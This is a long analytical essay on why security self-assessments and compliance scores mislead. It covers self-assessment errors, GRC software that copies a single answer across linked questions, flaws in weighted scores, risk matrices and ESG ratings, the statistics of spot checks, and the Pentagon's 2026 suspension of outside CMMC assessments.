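The people who complete a security self-assessment are often the people who run the security. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the firms certifying US defence contractors, had to meet the same 110 requirements as the contractors. In an August 2026 letter to the Pentagon, it conceded that its self-assessments, "despite our best efforts", had lacked the rigour of the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed (The Cyber AB, 2026). It blamed a conflict of interest. An employee who reports a gap to the company's leaders may appear to be reporting a personal failure.

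The letter also argued that there is no substitute for third-party verification, which is the business of the firms The Cyber AB accredits. The confession therefore helps the letter's case, and the letter didn't give the scores that would show how large the errors were. Still, the explanation is plausible and doesn't require anyone to lie. A security manager who spent last year installing a login system will tend to remember the systems it covers, and may not look for the forgotten server it doesn't cover. It helps if someone who didn't build the control answers the question about it, though it helps more if managers visibly reward people for finding gaps.

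Respondents also misread what a question covers. The Pentagon's 110 requirements break down into 320 "assessment objectives", about three for each requirement. A contractor that answers from the short wording of the requirement may satisfy two objectives and overlook the third. Some questions also need a legal or technical judgement. For example, a contractor has to decide whether an outside supplier counts as a cloud provider and, if so, whether it meets the government's standard. The Cyber AB complained that the guidance on this is inadequate. MORSE admitted that it had used an outside email host that fell short of that standard.

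An organisation can answer every question about its own systems accurately and still leave out a supplier's system, which may be the one an intruder is most likely to get in through. Agencies in New South Wales didn't have to report whether they complied with a requirement if a third party ran the control. The state's auditors found that this happened most with the requirements meant to prevent attacks. Meanwhile, the number of reported incidents involving systems that third parties owned or managed nearly tripled in a year.

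Other errors come from answering without looking at evidence. Someone in each of the two agencies without a security plan must have thought that a plan existed, that a draft was near enough, or that no one would ask to see it. The audit also found that seven of the nine agencies hadn't changed the standard wording of their attestation to reflect their situation. A questionnaire can discourage unchecked answers by offering "we have not checked" as well as "yes" and "no". Without that option, a busy respondent who believes a control is probably there will tick "yes".

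Asking for more documents only partly solves the problem. The Cyber AB described writing risk assessments to match the wording of the controls and the keywords that assessors look for. It spent a lot of staff time on these and thought they did little for its security. Evidence is most useful when it comes from ordinary work, such as a log of who used a system last week, because nobody wrote it for the assessment.

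A correct answer can also become wrong. The Cyber AB found that adding a new device or cloud service could move sensitive information outside the part of its network that the government had assessed. MORSE had a new result but kept the old one on file. Crowell & Moring notes that no rule expressly requires a contractor to update its score when an outside assessor gives it a lower one, though not updating it is legally risky. A change in the standard can also make an answer wrong. An Australian agency that truthfully claimed Level 2 in October 2023 might not have qualified in December, even if its systems were unchanged, because the government had tightened its rules on login and backups.

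Finally, organisations often have a financial incentive to report a high score. Defence contractors have to post a score to compete for certain contracts, and the person who sued over MORSE's score alleged that the company gave the government false security information to win work. The False Claims Act gives contractors a reason to report accurately. LOGZONE settled for about 74% of the roughly $682,000 the Navy had paid it under the two contracts, probably more than any profit it made on them. But a penalty of that size deters only a company that expects to be found out. Crowell & Moring advises contractors to consider having outside assessments done under attorney-client privilege, so that the government is less able to use the findings against them. This may be sound legal advice, but it also gives a contractor a way to learn that its score is wrong without creating evidence that others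 can see.

None of the audits separates these causes, so it is unclear which does the most damage, but the direction of the errors is a clue. Confusion about scope should make some ratings too low, as it apparently did among the federal agencies in Australia, whereas rewards for a high score should push ratings up. New South Wales doesn't quite fit the second explanation. The state set no minimum level and let agencies choose not to implement a requirement, yet all nine still overstated something. They may have wanted to look good to ministers anyway, but it is at least as likely that they hadn't checked.

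### How software copies a wrong answer

Many companies now have to answer overlapping questionnaires under several laws and standards, and they use governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software to avoid repeating work. The software links similar questions so that one answer can serve for several. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Amplifier Effect* how this can turn one mistake into many. They examined the code of two EU-funded products for small and medium-sized companies, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which they describe as their own tools.

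When a user saves an answer to a question in either product, the software copies the answer and its evidence to every linked question, including those linked only through another question. Several recorded answers can therefore reflect a single decision by the user. An AI service can also propose new links between questions, and if someone accepts them, the software copies later answers to more questions.

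In their example, a company answers yes to the first question in the table below and attaches a report from a program that scans software for known security flaws. The self-assessment tool copies the answer and the report to the other three questions, but the scan covered only one of the product's three components.

| Source of the question | Question | What the scan report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
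| EU Cyber Resilience Act, on product security | Does the risk assessment cover known vulnerabilities? | Whether anyone assessed the other two components |
| ISO/IEC 27001, a security management standard | Is technical vulnerability management in place? | Whether the company fixes the flaws that it finds |
| NIS2, an EU law on the security of important organisations | Are there measures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities? | Whether the company tells anyone about them |
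| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Are products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale? | Whether the other two components have such flaws |

Kekatos and colleagues stress that all four answers inherit the mistake about the scan. The table suggests a further problem, that the questions don't mean the same thing. Suppose the company had scanned all three components and found a serious flaw. It could truthfully say that its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and the software would then record that the product has none. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they would turn a correct answer into a false one by the fourth question.

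The paper gives a formula for how far an answer can spread:

A = 1 + k(F - 1)

Here A is the number of compliance claims that rest on one answer, F is the number of frameworks (laws or standards) the company reports against, and k is the average number of linked questions in each additional framework. With k = 3 and F = 4, one answer supports 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. If the company reports against a single framework, the answer supports only 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 claim. The paper puts k between 2 and 5 for typical sets of questions, which gives between 7 and 16 claims for four frameworks. These are upper bounds, because the real number depends on how many links a company's software contains.

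Copying doesn't necessarily increase the share of wrong answers. Suppose ten questions mean the same thing, and a respondent has a 10% chance of getting any one of them wrong. If the respondent answers each separately, and the mistakes are independent, the expected number of errors is one. If the software copies a single answer ten times, the expected number is still one, but there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of ten. The danger is that a reader will take ten matching answers under four different frameworks as ten pieces of support, when they all rest on one person's judgement and one attached file. Copying has an advantage if someone finds the mistake, because the correction can spread in the same way.

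AI-drafted answers make it less likely that a company will answer accurately. The assistant in CYBER-BRIDGE finds questions similar to the one on the screen, drafts answers to all of them and shows them together so the user can accept them all at once. People tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion even when they could check it, which psychologists call automation bias. A small company without a security specialist may also have no one who could spot a bad draft. In both products, the user can also give the AI any instruction, including to write answers that favour the company.

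Kekatos and colleagues scored thirteen GRC products on six design features, such as whether each copied answer needs its own sign-off and whether the software compares answers with data from the company's systems. Their own two products scored as the most exposed, which they attribute to a deliberate choice to save small companies work. They had looked inside only those two and scored the eleven commercial products from public descriptions, which may make those products look less exposed than they are.

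The paper analyses design and doesn't measure behaviour, so we don't know how often users accept a bad draft or how many false claims the copying has produced. The assessment screen does list the other assessments that an answer will reach, so some users may notice and go back to check. Kekatos and colleagues propose using the software's records to see how quickly people answer and whether answers become more favourable when AI helps. They would also put the same ten questions to the AI twice, asking once for neutral advice and once for advice that favours the company. They hadn't run these tests when the paper appeared.

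Their main recommendation is that the software ask for confirmation before it copies an answer over an existing one, or from an optional question to a mandatory one. This would catch some errors but probably not the one in their example. A company completing its first assessment has mostly blank questions, and if the linked questions are all mandatory, neither condition applies and the software would still copy the yes without asking. Requiring confirmation for every copy would cover this case but lose much of the time the software is meant to save. A small company could instead confirm only the copies that matter most, starting with any question whose honest answer might stop a product from going on sale.

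## Combining answers into a score

An organisation can answer every question correctly and still publish a misleading score. To turn a hundred answers into one number, someone has to decide how much each answer counts and whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Those decisions aren't visible in the number itself. Most of the research on this problem looks at ESG ratings, because several firms rate the same companies and outsiders can compare the results. But the problem is easier to see in the SPRS score, because its scoring rule is published.

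### Ten gaps, 60 points or 100

Two hypothetical defence contractors, Alder and Birch, each fail ten of the 110 requirements. Alder fails ten that are worth 5 points each and scores 110 - 50 = 60. Birch fails ten that are worth 1 point each and scores 100.

The difference is deliberate, since the weights reflect how much damage each gap could do. They are useful because a simple count of failures would rank Alder and Birch as equals.

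But a reader can't tell from the score which requirements a contractor failed. A third contractor, Cedar, fails only the requirements to limit access to authorised users and to protect against malicious software. Each failure deducts 5 points, so Cedar also scores 100. Most customers would rather send their drawings to Birch, with its ten small gaps, than to Cedar. A score of 60 could likewise mean ten failures or fifty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a requirement that doesn't apply to a contractor counts as met, so a perfect score of 110 doesn't always mean that the contractor has 110 working controls.

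Subtracting points also assumes that each gap does the same damage regardless of the others. A stolen password does more harm at a company that keeps no logs, because nobody there will notice the intruder. Yet the rule deducts the same 5 points for missing logs whether or not the passwords are weak.

### Why an average of maturity levels misleads

Suppose a company uses a five-level maturity model to rate how well it protects its office network, website, email and remote login. It gives itself a 5 for each of the first three and a 1 for remote login. The average is 4, which sounds good, but an intruder can get in through the remote login.

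The four controls average 4 however they are arranged, but the effect of the weak one depends on the arrangement. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the three level 5 controls stops 95% of attacks, the level 1 control stops 20%, and the controls succeed or fail independently. If they guard four separate entrances and an attacker tries them all, the probability of keeping the attacker out is only 0.95³ × 0.20, or about 17%. If the attacker instead has to get past all four in turn, the probability that the attack succeeds is 0.05³ × 0.80, or 0.01%.

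When each control guards a separate entrance, the lowest level is a better summary than the average. The Australian government takes this approach when it counts only the agencies that have reached Level 2 on all the Essential Eight. The lowest level understates the protection that layered controls provide, so a designer has to know how the controls work together before choosing how to combine their ratings.

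Averaging is also a problem because maturity levels are ranks, not quantities. Level 4 is better than level 2, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. An average treats all the steps as equal, which can put organisations in the wrong order.

Suppose one company has two systems at level 3, for an average of 3, and a rival has one at level 4 and one at level 1, for an average of 2.5. The first company appears to be ahead. But if tests show that controls at levels 1 to 5 stop 0%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of attacks, the first company's systems stop 20% on average and the rival's stop 40%. The order reverses even though no rating has changed. A summary that uses only the order of the levels, such as the lowest level or the number of systems at level 3 or above, can't reverse in this way. Any questionnaire that adds up points, including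 Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, can produce the same reversal unless the points reflect measured differences.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations combine two ranks in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and cells usually coloured red, yellow or green. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity and traffic-light colours, and notes that people recommend them especially when there is little data. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox pointed out that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can put risks in the wrong order.

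Suppose that in a risk matrix with four cells, likelihood counts as high from 50% and severity from £5 million, and the largest possible loss is £10 million. A risk is red if both are high, yellow if one is, and green if neither is. Its expected loss is its likelihood multiplied by its severity.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in the warehouse | 45% | £3 million | Green | £1.35 million |
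| Late deliveries | 65% | £1 million | Yellow | £0.65 million |
| Fire in the factory | 5% | £7 million | Yellow | £0.35 million |

A manager who followed the colours would deal with the flood last, although its expected loss is larger than that of the other two risks combined. The flood falls just below the cutoff for a higher rating on both axes, and the matrix doesn't show how close it is.

In this example, as is common in practice, small losses tend to happen often and large ones rarely. In all three rows, the chance and the loss (as a share of £10 million) add up to 0.75. Any green risk on that line has an expected loss above £1.25 million, and any yellow risk has an expected loss of £1.25 million or less. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between green and yellow backwards, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's general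 result that a random ranking can beat the matrix when likelihood falls as severity rises.

A company may have good reasons not to rank risks by expected loss. If a £7 million fire would bankrupt it, it is right to worry about the fire first. But a manager who has the estimates in the table can weigh them directly and doesn't need the colours. Without such estimates, the colours are based on guesses.

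Some organisations also multiply the two ranks. The publisher Wolters Kluwer points to safety guidance from the UK's aviation regulator that appears to do this, making a "remote" and "hazardous" risk look twice as bad as an "improbable" and "major" one. Matrices also remain a popular recommendation. A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, examined 30 papers that promoted and demonstrated them. One flaw it lists is range compression, where very different risks share a cell. In the matrix above, expected losses of £2.5 million and £10 million would both be red.

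### Why ESG raters disagree

ESG raters combine far more information than a risk matrix does, and they often rate the same company differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Its main sample was the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the scores always rise and fall together. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. Agreement was weakest on governance, with a correlation of 0.30. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could score below average with another rater.

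To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and his co-authors obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings, such as a measure of water use, and sorted them into 64 categories. They then estimated the weight each rater gave each category, which let them reproduce 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings. Finally, they split the difference between each pair of raters into three parts.

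A rater that covers only labour practices and emissions, and weights them equally, would rate a company 6 out of 10 if the company scored 8 for labour practices and 4 for emissions. The table shows how another rater could reach a different number by changing one thing.

| Source of disagreement | What the other rater does | Its rating | Share of actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Judges labour practices by court cases instead of staff turnover, and gives a 2 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 | 56% |
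| Scope | Also covers lobbying, and gives a 0 | (8 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 4 | 38% |
| Weights | Counts labour practices three times as much as emissions | (3 × 8 + 4) / 4 = 7 | 6% |

The shares in the last column are averages over all pairs of raters. They depend somewhat on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope contributed as much as measurement, while weights still contributed least. Scope was also the largest source of disagreement in most comparisons with MSCI, which separately scores how relevant each issue is to a company. In 2017 data, measurement was again the largest source.

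Disagreement about scope and weights may be harmless, since investors can reasonably want different things from a rating, but disagreement about measurement is harder to defend. Whether a company's chair is also its chief executive is public record, yet the raters' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying and indigenous rights, some pairs of raters tended to reach opposite conclusions.

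Weights can still matter despite their small share. A contractor with ten gaps scored 60 or 100 depending on the weights. Weights matter less when companies that do well on one part tend to do well on the others, because almost any set of weights then gives a similar total.

The study also found that the raters agreed more about environmental performance as a whole (0.53) than about water (0.36) or energy (0.38). One likely reason is that errors in separate categories partly cancel out when combined, so a total can be more reliable than its parts.

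But errors cancel only if they are independent, and some of these weren't. A rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and category being scored. It may arise because an analyst who covers a whole company lets a general impression influence every score. It may also arise because some raters won't give a good score on a question the company left unanswered, whatever its performance, and a company that skips one question may skip many. Either way, ten good category scores from one rater are weaker evidence than ten from people working separately.

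### Do the ratings follow conduct or promises?

Raters could all agree and still be wrong about how companies behave. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared scores with companies' records. It covered 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018, and 2,428 other funds run by the same institutions in the same years.

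The companies in the ESG funds had higher ESG scores, but they also had more violations of labour and environmental law, paid more in fines and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Companies that voluntarily disclosed more had higher scores, but the scores had no relation to compliance records or actual emissions. Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of conduct because they depend partly on how hard regulators look, but the emissions result doesn't have that weakness.

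In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) separated what companies promise from what they achieve. They counted reports, policies, activities and targets as promises, and outcomes and controversies as results. To avoid choosing weights, they ranked one company above another only if it did at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. A company's score was the number of companies ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

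A 2022 study of 7,232 companies found that ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE tended to be higher where results were worse, and that companies hadn't kept their promises even 15 years later. A portfolio of the best-rated tenth of each industry had 40% higher emissions than the market.

The revised paper, Bams and van der Kroft's *Tilting the wrong firms?* (2026), changes part of this conclusion but confirms that ratings mostly follow promises. It covers 9,130 companies in 77 countries up to 2022. Companies with carbon policies and targets had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale, depending on the rater. Actual emissions had no significant effect on ratings from MSCI, FTSE or Sustainalytics. At S&P, a 1% cut in emissions went with a gain of 0.00021 points, which implies that a company halving its emissions would gain only about 0.015 points.

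In the newer data, however, promises from the previous four years do predict better results today. The link is strongest for green investment, weaker for direct emissions, and weak or absent for business ethics, labour practices and privacy. Bams and van der Kroft now argue that high ratings often identify companies in transition, and that investors who buy shares in these companies may help them improve.

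This more hopeful reading needs some caution. Their definition of a company in transition covers 74% of the sample, because it includes every company with middling results, whatever it has promised. A company may also announce a target that it already expects to meet, in which case the promise predicts the improvement without causing it. The "promises" also include some actions, such as a safety training programme. The finding that ratings follow policies and disclosure more closely than results is better supported. It appears in both versions of the paper, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

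### The raters' reply, and what the EU makes them disclose

Raters can reply that they never meant to measure virtue. MSCI says one goal of its ratings is to measure a company's resilience to long-term environmental, social and governance risks that matter in its industry. If a drinks company pumps water in a dry region, a rating of its financial exposure depends on whether a shortage or a new law would hurt its profits. Villagers whose wells run dry affect the rating only if they can cost the company money. A heavy polluter that has prepared well for a carbon tax could deserve a high score on such a rating.

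This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a rating as a measure of good conduct, but many funds encourage that mistake. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample and found that 22 contained language giving ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid shares without mentioning the financial consequences. An investor in such a fund could think they are paying for good conduct when the rating measures financial exposure. The reply also doesn't explain why raters disagree about facts as simple as who chairs the board.

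It is hard to say which rater is right because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check them against, as Berg (2025) points out in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*. A credit rater's forecasts, by contrast, can eventually be compared with actual defaults. Berg expects the disagreement to persist. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still find some signal in the ratings despite the noise, especially in their relationship with stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

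The EU has also left the choice of method to the raters, but it now requires them to explain that choice. Since July 2026, Regulation 2024/3005 on ESG rating activities has required raters that operate in the EU to disclose whether a rating measures financial risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both. They must also describe their methods, their data sources and the limitations of each. If they combine environmental, social and governance factors into one rating, they must disclose the weight of each factor.

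These disclosures should help an investor who has mistaken a measure of a company's exposure to risk for a measure of its good conduct. They will probably help less with disagreement between raters. Weights are the easiest part of a rating method to publish, but they accounted for only 6% of the disagreement in the study of six raters. A general description of methods won't necessarily show why two raters gave the same company different marks for its labour practices.

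### Building a score that readers can check

The easiest improvement is to show the parts next to the total. Birch could report "100, with ten 1-point gaps" and Cedar "100, with two 5-point gaps", so customers could tell the two scores apart. A company may not want to tell attackers which controls are missing, but it can publish the counts and give the details to customers in confidence.

A few failures are so serious that no number of strengths should make up for them. The Pentagon's certification rules follow this principle. According to the compliance guide Ancitus, a contractor that wants to finish some requirements after its assessment needs at least 88 points, and it can't postpone any requirement worth more than 1 point, except for encryption that is in use but lacks the required validation. Birch and Cedar both score 100, but Birch might qualify, depending on which requirements it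 failed, while Cedar could not. Whoever designs a score should choose these critical requirements before seeing any results and keep the list short, because if nearly everyone fails, managers will start granting exceptions.

Publishing the weights lets readers disagree with them, but it also shows companies which criteria would raise their scores most easily. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia, 2024) found that companies' reported performance on a criterion improved within the same month that a leading rater gave it more weight, with no evidence of real changes in behaviour. Keeping the weights secret is not a good solution, because companies can learn about them from their dealings with the rater while the public can't. It is better to put the weight on results that are hard to fake, such as a measured drop in injuries, than on the existence of a policy. When the weights change, the scorer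 should recalculate the previous year's score with the new weights, so that readers can tell whether a company improved or only the formula changed.

Finally, the scorer should test whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights. Suppose a buyer gives three suppliers ten tests in each of three areas and records how many each supplier passes.

| Supplier | Access | Backups | Training | Equal weights | Access counts double | Training counts double |
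|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| Stone | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Vale | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.75 |

Vale comes last every time, and no set of weights could put it above Reed or Stone, because it doesn't beat either of them in any area. The order of Reed and Stone depends on the weights. With equal weights Stone wins by a third of a point, but a buyer who published only that column would make the choice look more certain than it is. The buyer should report that Vale is the weakest and that Reed is better on access and Stone on training, then choose according to which weakness would do more harm.

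## Checking the answers

A score with sensible weights is still wrong if the answers behind it are wrong. The customer who receives it can accept the answers unchecked, test a few of them, or require someone independent to assess them all. Each option costs more than the one before, and in July 2026 the US Department of Defense decided that its plans for independent assessment had gone too far. Knowing how much a few tests can reveal helps in judging that decision.

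### What ten tests can reveal

Suppose a supplier has answered yes to 110 questions, and 20% of those answers are false. A customer picks ten answers at random and asks for the evidence. Each has a 0.8 chance of being true, so the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or 0.11. The customer will therefore find at least one false answer with a probability of 0.89. (Strictly it is 0.90, because each true answer the customer draws leaves a slightly higher share of false ones among the rest.)

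Finding a false answer justifies a closer look, but finding none is weaker evidence than most people would expect. If 9.5% of the answers were false, thirty random tests would still all pass 5% of the time. Thirty passes therefore rule out only false rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With thirty or more tests, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, if all of them pass.

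| Random tests | Chance of finding a false answer if 5% are false | If 10% are false | If 20% are false | Highest plausible false rate if every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | 99.9% | 10% |

These figures assume that the customer picks the answers to test at random and that the supplier doesn't know in advance which ones will be tested. They also assume that a test always exposes a false answer. If the tester misses half of the false answers, perhaps by accepting a policy document as proof that a control works, the chance of catching a supplier with 20% false answers in ten tests falls from 89% to 65%.

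Random tests are also likely to miss a single serious gap. If only one of the 110 answers is false, ten tests have a 9% chance of including it, and thirty have a 27% chance. It makes sense to test the few most important controls every time and choose the rest at random. For a defence contractor, the controls tested every time might include multifactor login, which The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) ranks as the most effective control against the attacks contractors report most.

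### When a check is worth its price

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a supplier's answers hide a serious gap. A spot check costs £2,000 and finds half of such gaps, while a full assessment costs £30,000 and finds 90%. The supplier fixes any gap that either one finds. The chance that a gap remains is then 20% with no check, 10% after a spot check and 2% after a full assessment.

If a remaining gap would cost the customer £100,000 on average, the expected cost, including the price of the check, is £20,000 with no check, £12,000 with a spot check and £32,000 with a full assessment, so the spot check is the best choice. With these invented figures, a spot check has a lower expected cost than no check once the loss exceeds £20,000, and a full assessment has a lower expected cost than a spot check once the loss exceeds £350,000. A company might reasonably trust its caterer's answers, spot-check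 the firm that stores its old invoices, and ask for a full assessment of its payroll provider.

If thieves steal a weapon design from a small machine shop that supplies the Pentagon, most of the harm falls on the military, so the shop has less reason than the Pentagon to pay for a thorough assessment. That is a good reason to let the customer decide how much checking a supplier needs, and perhaps to have the customer pay for some of it.

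Spot checks can also improve answers that nobody tests, if suppliers know they might be tested. Suppose a company would save $100,000 by claiming a control it doesn't have. If inspectors visit 2% of companies, a company that cares only about money will tell the truth only if the penalty exceeds $5 million ($100,000 / 0.02). If they visit 20%, that threshold falls to $500,000, roughly what LOGZONE paid in a settlement over its score. But the threat of a penalty does little to prevent honest mistakes.

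### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was the Pentagon's attempt to check contractors' claims about their own security. It began in 2020, and the Pentagon simplified it in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity. Phase I started in November 2025 and required only self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many contractors with sensitive information to hire an accredited private assessor. The assessor would examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A certificate would generally last three years.

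On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and told contracting officers to remove requirements for these assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The order also covered the government-run assessments at CMMC's highest level. The Pentagon says it will meanwhile enforce the 110 requirements through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

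The War Department's first argument was cost. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs" (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Official estimates of these costs differ widely because they count different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers, for a small company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
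| Pentagon | Fee to the outside assessor | About $31,000 |
| Pentagon | The whole first assessment, including the fee and the company's preparation | About $102,000 |
| Small Business Administration | Total compliance cost with a self-assessment | Up to about $388,600 |
| Small Business Administration | Total compliance cost with an outside assessment | Up to about $593,800 |

The Pentagon's estimates, which CSIS reports, assume that the contractor has already put the security controls in place, as contractors with sensitive information have had to do since 2017. The larger figures come from the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026). By its numbers, a firm that only assesses itself may still pay about 65% of what a firm with an outside assessment pays, and suspending Phase II doesn't remove that cost. The difference of about $205,000 is twice the Pentagon's estimate for the entire assessment,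 which suggests that the two SBA figures also differ in something besides the assessor.

The cost argument is also awkward for the Pentagon, because a contractor facing a huge bill for new login tools and encryption in 2026 probably didn't have them when it was supposed to. Some of the bill is for licences and monitoring that every compliant company pays for each year, and a newcomer to defence work may never have claimed to comply. But if a contractor had already reported a high score, a large bill for fixing security gaps suggests that the score was wrong.

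### The shortage of assessors

The Pentagon's second argument, that there weren't enough assessors to meet the November deadline, is stronger. In December 2025, 92 authorised assessment firms had 633 certified assessors to draw on, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office. By August 2026 the Cyber AB, which accredits them, counted over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors.

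Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people can form at most 366 teams. SBA says that Phase II would have pushed more than 120,000 small businesses into the system. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each team would have to complete about 109 a year, or two a week, which is clearly too many. But SBA's figure seems to include firms that could have assessed themselves. If only a third needed an outside assessment, each team would have about 36 a year.

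Even that would have required a large increase. The assessment firms had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025, or roughly 100 a month, and at that pace 40,000 contractors would take more than thirty years. This isn't a forecast, because the pace was rising and most contractors didn't yet face a deadline. SBA's comparison of 120,000 businesses with "about 100 approved assessors" also overstates the shortage, since the 100 are firms with many assessors between them. Still, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had already said in May that the programme needed thousands of assessors.

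The Pentagon could have anticipated this. In March, GAO found that the Pentagon's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy, such as goals and assigned responsibilities, but only partly covered the seventh, outside factors that could make the programme fail. Officials told GAO that they hadn't assessed these factors, including a shortage of private assessors, because the factors were beyond the department's control. They said they could waive the requirement if problems arose. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problems and, if frequent, could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying what companies do. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document the risks and plan for them. Four months later, the suspension in effect waived the requirement for everyone.

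### Small firms, and the case that self-assessment had failed

The third argument was that CMMC drives small firms out of defence work. Davies said that costs, delays and the assessor shortage were "freezing critical suppliers out of the market", as MeriTalk reported. This argument has some merit. According to CSIS, large contractors have been demanding the stricter level of CMMC from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve sensitive information, in case it does later. A newcomer may also have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete for a first contract, while an established rival already has both.

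The Cyber AB replied in its August letter to the Pentagon that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses and had to meet the same 110 requirements. It admitted that some applicants failed. The comparison also understates the difficulty for other small businesses, since companies that sell security assessments should find security requirements easier to meet than a company that makes brackets.

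The letter's main argument was that self-assessment is a "failed methodology", even with the threat of prosecution for false claims. It says the Pentagon can't stop buying from industry and can't build an inspectorate large enough to visit every contractor, so it has to rely on private assessors. The record does look bad. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors didn't consistently meet the requirements, according to GAO, and in 2022 that all ten research contractors in a review had violated them, according to CSIS. LOGZONE, MORSE and the Cyber AB's own disappointing self-assessment are further evidence of the problem.

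Ten contractors are a small group, and one lapse among 110 requirements may be enough to count as a violation. These findings are good evidence that self-assessments often contain at least one error, but weaker evidence of how many contractors have gaps that a foreign intelligence service could use. The letter gives no figures on whether certified contractors have fewer breaches than others.

Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. The Cyber AB's assessment firms earn nothing from contractors that assess themselves, and the Cyber AB asks the Pentagon in its letter to protect the value of existing certificates. The Pentagon wants more suppliers and faster production. It also avoided having to issue waivers, which CSIS thinks might have been numerous. SBA exists to represent small firms. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon information chief, led CMMC in its early years. She defends it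 in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) and argues against loosening the standard. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but each party's figures are more credible when they go against its own interests.

### Where the reform stands

Davies has also made a more basic criticism of CMMC. "Compliance doesn't equal security", she said in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, because an assessment shows a company's state on one day and attacks never stop. She is right about that, but a self-assessment has the same weakness. Contractors with sensitive information still assess themselves only once every three years and confirm each year that they comply. Her argument is a reason to replace CMMC with continuous monitoring, not a reason for the Pentagon to keep the self-assessment and drop the outside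 check.

In its letter, the Cyber AB accepts part of the criticism. A certified contractor that changes its network significantly has to pay for another complete assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The Cyber AB proposes that assessors examine only what has changed, and that contractors who monitor their controls continuously face lighter assessments. It would also cut the minimum team from three assessors to two, so 1,100 people could form 550 teams instead of 366. Finally, it would replace the federal background checks that take assessors several months to complete. These changes would bring the assessment firms more business, but they would also directly address the shortage of assessors.

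A task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to review the programme. By then the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half favoured the pause and some reform. People chose whether to respond, so their views may not represent those of contractors as a whole. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a post from a company that sells CMMC services, says that internal summaries covered 997 responses, of which only 509 came from the defence industry. It cites a Federal News Network investigation in which respondents often blamed software licences, paperwork and confusion over which information needs protection, though some complained about the price of outside assessments.

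In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says they include more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. Nobody had yet approved these options, and there was no new deadline. The underlying security requirements still apply. Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may even increase contractors' legal risk under the False Claims Act.

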